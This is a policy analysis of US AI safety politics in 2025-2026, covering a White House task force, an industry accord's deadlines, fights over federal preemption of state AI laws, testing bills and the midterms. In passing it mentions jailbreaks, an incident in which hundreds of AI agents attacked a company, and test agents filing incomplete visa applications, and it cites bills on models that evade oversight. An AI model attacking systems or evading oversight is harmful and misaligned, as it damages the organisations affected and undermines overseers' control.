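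These subjects are close to those on the advocates' list, although Sacks had argued only a month earlier that existing law was nearly enough. A White House study of model control would have been hard to imagine when Vance spoke in Paris.

Michael's committee may produce the most useful result. It is to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the message to the companies was "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

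Clayton went further on 17 October, saying that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the SIF was considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent it from happening again.

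Mandatory reporting would be a notable change for an administration that had relied on voluntary measures. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a version of it in its comment on the AI Action Plan. If the SIF recommends mandatory reporting, the visa applications and Hugging Face will probably have influenced it more than the institute did. But Clayton said he didn't want to hold companies back, so he may settle for a well-organised voluntary system.

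Another possibility is that Clayton will allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That would revive the main idea in Demis Hassabis's proposal, which Trump had declined to adopt weeks earlier.

### Public interest groups

Trump's announcement called for the SIF to engage consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. A safety non-profit is a public interest group by any ordinary meaning, so Clayton could invite one without new permission.

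Such groups have no obvious place in the reported division of work, however. A working group handles the accord with the companies and a committee handles critical infrastructure, but no committee or official is responsible for public interest groups. Clayton's comments after the first meeting were about a dialogue with "those frontier labs". Crowell & Moring told its clients that industry might have opportunities to engage with the SIF.

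It is unclear whether any safety organisation has met the SIF. Reports of the October meeting describe discussions among officials, and the White House's statement on the December meeting names only the six companies. These accounts are brief and cover only two meetings, so Clayton's staff could have spoken to a non-profit at another time. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published advice for the SIF in October, but this doesn't show that the SIF asked for the advice or read it.

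### The milestones of 3 December

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates for parts of the accord, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
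| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to judge. Anyone can check in January whether six companies have announced a process, and a company that hasn't hired an auditor will have to explain to the administration why it hasn't complied when its competitors have. Biden's 2023 commitments had no comparable deadlines.

The schedule is also a little odd, because the auditors should start work a month before the companies have minimum standards, and so may at first have no common standards to audit against. Starting early could be an advantage if the auditors help write the standards, but a company can then choose an auditor who wants lenient ones. The boards are only aiming to meet by 31 January, so the SIF may have to finish its report before it knows much about how the accord works in practice.

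CAISSI, the government's testing unit, has no role in the four layers. Officials were reportedly moving some of its staff to the White House in October, so its experts may be helping out of public view. But a company can meet every milestone without letting CAISSI test a model.

At the December meeting, officials and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The assessment may well be right, but support from independent cryptographers would have made it more convincing, since the companies were commenting on the dangers of their own discoveries.

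### Safety policy without the non-profits

On one reading, safety advocates won the argument that autumn, after they had lost their access. The President signed a text about alignment, bioweapons and models that break into computers. His intelligence chief talked about mandatory reporting, and his science council was studying how to control models.

Advocates were only partly responsible for these developments. Officials had seen the danger for themselves in the companies' own accidents, including one in which hundreds of agents attacked a company. But advocates had spent years developing the proposals that officials now turned to, including outside evaluation and incident reports, so their ideas could influence policy even when they took no part in the discussions.

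The competing reading is that companies gained a role in policymaking but independent advocates did not. The evidence that companies gained one is very strong, since six of them signed the accord, negotiated the dates, and will write its standards and choose their own auditors. Independent advocates probably did not, but this is less certain because the evidence is that a few public accounts do not mention non-profits.

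Both readings can be true, since one is about the content of policy and the other about who takes part in making it. Anthropic complicates the second reading, because its staff are safety advocates and Amodei signed the accord in person. Of his three September proposals, the one on outside evaluators is closest to the accord. The accord lets companies coordinate on standards, but it doesn't let them coordinate on a slower pace, which was the point of his essay.

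Anthropic can't represent the whole movement, though, and some advocates regard it as part of the problem. A coalition led by the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit run by Brendan Steinhauser, has sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's company, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of developing more powerful models while knowing they can't control them. They want the work to stop, whereas the accord lets it continue under the companies' own supervision. Five of the accord's six signatories are defendants.

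## Congress, the states and allied governments compared

Safety non-profits got little from the White House in 2025 and 2026, but they helped defeat one of its priorities in Congress and win laws on frontier models in some states. The difference is clearest in the long fight over preemption (federal action that overrides or blocks state laws), because many of the same companies, campaigners and officials took part in each round.

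### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. They used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but limits a bill to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband grants. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Cruz was adding $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme.

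David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the ban on state AI laws, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Their best argument was that a start-up selling nationwide may have to bear the cost of following dozens of different laws. But the ban included no national rules to replace the state ones. Dario Amodei called this "the worst of both worlds" in an op-ed quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

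The opposition to the moratorium was broad. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Teamsters union worried about workers, the National Fair Housing Alliance about consumers, and the Institute for Family Studies about child pornography. Encode, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, wrote mainly about deepfake pornography and fraud, evidently because it thought these would persuade more senators than loss of control over AI.

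On Sunday 29 June Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most vocal Republican critic, agreed on a compromise with Cruz. The ban would have lasted five years and exempted state rules on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. Tennessee had passed the first state law against cloning musicians' voices, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

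That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the compromise might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal on Monday. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it, MeriTalk reported, so not all 99 senators had opposed the idea from the start.

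Safety groups can fairly claim some credit. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* said Blackburn might not have changed her mind without Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI. But it described the vote as a victory for critics of the technology industry in general, because Blackburn had been willing to accept a ban that spared children and artists. It suggested that a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's brief compromise supports this, though nobody can prove it.

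### The defence bill and the executive order

Lawmakers tried again less than five months after the defeat, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had thought it might deter them from doing so soon. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal standard, and House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December, after objections from both parties. Safety groups had again campaigned against preemption alongside child-safety groups and state officials.

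Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate had rejected the same financial pressure in July.

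An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this point at every stage. But a state may still weaken its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its grants.

The White House also wanted a statute, and on 20 March 2026 it published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

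### What the order achieved

The administration got its best result in Colorado. The state's 2024 law tried to prevent AI systems from discriminating, for example when they help decide who gets a job. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on notifying people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, although Polis, a Democrat, had had doubts about the original law since he signed it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that an administration proposal in July still targeted the version Colorado had repealed.

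The administration has had less success in Minnesota. The state banned tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with fines of up to $500,000. xAI sued, and the Justice Department backed it, arguing that the law also covers constitutional conduct, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to ask, and that xAI appealed. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

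Other states continued to regulate AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the CCIA's own assumptions.

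The Colorado law was about discrimination and the Minnesota law was about sexual images. In both cases the Justice Department opposed protections that civil rights or child-safety groups care about most, rather than laws on catastrophic risk.

### State laws on frontier models

Three states have laws that come much closer to what safety advocates want:

- California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.
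- New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.
- Illinois has a frontier safety law too, which the authors of a June 2026 bill in Congress grouped with the other two.

The clearest evidence of advocates' access comes from California. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills there, and Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 53. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Advocates kept their access after that defeat and won with the milder SB 53.

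Republican states have shown interest but have been less productive so far. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with three duties for AI companies: making their safety protocols public, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. He withdrew it in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

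### Bills that combine safety with preemption

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on model testing, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and what they do about models that evade oversight. Violations could cost $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these duties, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that audits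 would take place twice a year.

In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though not laws on their use. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new standards.

The offer was difficult for safety groups because it contained much of what they had wanted from Washington since 2023. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it over preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding the states a "generational mistake". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state and supported a petition there with Encode, the consumer group Public Citizen and others. Encode says the petition collected more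 than 3,800 signatures.

Safety groups had a reasonable case for refusing. Fiefia later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and Congress might not update its own rules any faster. The groups may also have been reluctant to desert the allies who had helped them defeat the moratorium. But most states have no frontier law, and a federal one would have covered states where campaigns for such a law may never succeed.

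Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold in Biden's revoked order. It would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would protect state rules on children, companies that use AI and government purchases. The allies would therefore keep most of their laws, but the safety groups would lose the chance to win stronger ones of their own. This is close to the deal Transformer had expected lawmakers to accept.

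The National Governors Association reached a similar position in November 2026. Governors of both parties wanted Washington to handle risks of national and international scope and states to keep authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia also wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks. Governors and state legislators were valuable allies against a total ban on state AI laws, but some would let Congress take over the subject safety advocates care about most.

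### Testing bills

Congress was more supportive of CAISI, the government's testing unit, than the White House was. When the House science committee voted in June to establish the unit in law, its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also promised to work on raising the proposed funding, Roll Call reported. By November, Obernolte's side hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current allocation.

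The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, goes further than anything the White House has accepted. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The deadline partly addresses Sacks's complaint that testing would leave companies waiting for a bureaucracy.

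Like Trump's June order, the bill gives testing to a security agency, so non-profits might learn little about the results. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. So Congress can adopt the advocates' policy without giving them a larger role.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Voters cared about AI, but many were angry about issues other than catastrophic risk. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democratic victories to opposition to data centres.

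Public First, a pro-safety political funding group backed by Anthropic and Amodei among others, put more than $63 million into the elections, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen supports, spent at least $54 million and won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which gives these figures, notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its higher success rate is therefore weak evidence of which group voters preferred.

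The new members include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. But the campaign against Bores angered many OpenAI employees, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

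These victories will give advocates more sympathetic listeners than they had in 2024, when they were losing ground in Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have already formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. She would normally become the committee's chair in January.

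Trahan changed her position after the election. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than the FRONTIER Act does. She also wants companies to disclose and audit their work on AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. If he and his colleagues fail to pass the earlier version before January, the form of preemption the White House wants probably won't pass for two years.

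Passing new safety rules will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need votes from at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Democrats can still hold hearings and demand documents without Trump's agreement, which may be their most useful new power for finding out whom the White House has consulted.

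### Britain and the International AI Safety Report

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris and nearly four months before Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

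Britain's centre-left government made much the same change of vocabulary as Trump's, and also moved away from work on bias. Kyle may partly have wanted to please Washington, since Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration and hoped for a trade deal. The word "security" alone is weak evidence that a government has shut out safety advocates. The British institute kept far more money and staff than CAISI and continued to publish. In July 2025 it set up the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

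The changes that Britain did not copy reveal more about the Trump administration. For example, the administration ordered the unit to stop publishing and dismissed its director within days because of his former employer.

The United States also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work, said American officials had commented on drafts. About 30 countries and international organisations supported the report, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States had backed the first edition, which was prepared mostly while Biden was president.

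The refusal is a loss for the advocates, because the report summarises research on the risks they worry about and does not recommend a particular policy to governments. The administration gave no detailed public explanation, but the refusal may reflect Trump's dislike of international bodies more than any objection to the report's findings. In January 2026 he had ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

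### Civil rights, labour and consumer groups

Other groups that had been close to Biden also lost influence. In early 2025, Trump removed Democratic members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board and the FTC, which deal with discrimination, workers' rights and consumer protection. These removals attacked institutions more directly than anything that happened to the AI Safety Institute.

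Civil rights groups also did worse than safety groups on AI policy. The AI Action Plan called for removing references to diversity from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it kept tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Labour had a mixed record with the administration. Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies in March 2025, but he had also chosen a Labor Secretary whom the Teamsters' president supported. Despite that connection, the union did not persuade the White House on AI. The Teamsters called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people", but the White House continued to pursue preemption after the moratorium failed.

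Child-safety groups did better than AI safety advocates. In his December order, Trump said that the federal law he wanted should not override state protections for children. AI safety advocates got no similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. The reason may simply be that child safety is popular with Republican voters and Blackburn had shown that the issue could defeat a bill.

This comparison weakens explanations that apply only to AI safety, such as the administration's contempt for effective altruism. It can't rule them out, because officials did single out "doomers" for abuse. The comparison is also more informative about policy and institutions than about meetings, because nobody has published a count of how often the White House met with civil rights, union, consumer and safety groups under Biden and Trump. Safety groups may have fared better or worse than the others in getting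 meetings.

### Weighing the explanations

Rivalry with China is the least convincing explanation. Industry groups cited it constantly, and after the moratorium failed, the head of the Meta-backed American Edge Project said China would benefit. Yet the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues, though none had shipped. Anthropic and several safety groups had asked for tighter controls. Officials can argue that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, but a government that put the rivalry first would have had good reason to listen to the advocates on chip exports. A country can also adopt safety rules without ignoring the race. Gold noted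 that Trump's call to leave AI alone contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

Partisan association explains much of the hostility to Anthropic. The company had hired Biden's advisers, and Amodei had supported Kamala Harris, while many of its opponents donated generously to Trump's party. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But party loyalty does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because Republican advocates also struggled to get what they wanted. In May 2026 Bannon and other conservatives asked Trump for mandatory testing and did not get it. Fortune (2026) found that most Americans, including most Republicans, feared AI's effect on jobs, so safety was not an unpopular cause in Trump's party.

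Officials may also have sincerely disagreed with the advocates about the danger. Such disagreement explains the content of policy quite well, since officials showed little interest in catastrophic risk while they thought it speculative, then acted on cyber attacks once Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened them. It explains less well who took part. When officials came to share some of the advocates' fears, they consulted companies, and the published accounts of those talks do not show non-profits returning too. Officials may have made a practical judgement, rather than a prejudiced one, that companies with access to the models could tell them more.

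A dislike of regulation fits more of the evidence. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and his officials later fought state laws on discrimination and nude images as well as proposals about frontier models. That would explain why so many kinds of campaigners lost at once. Not all conservatives shared this dislike. The 17 Republican governors who opposed the moratorium said they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, but wanted to keep their power to protect citizens. The administration's views were closer to those of Silicon Valley investors. Vance had been one, at a firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*.

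The technology industry's access to Trump helps explain why the White House and Congress acted so differently. Large companies lobbied both. In the Senate they needed a majority, and governors, parents and unions were lobbying senators too. At the White House, Sacks could reportedly delay an order with one phone call.

The industry did not agree on one policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic supported the testing order that Sacks delayed. Because of the industry's access, Trump heard both sides of that argument from people in the industry. Dislike of regulation and the industry's access probably explain most of the non-profits' loss. The two are hard to separate because Trump's first AI advisers came from the industry and shared its views. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate ties between the White House and technology companies. Calendars and emails from those investigations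 could show whether officials turned safety groups away or never thought of inviting them.
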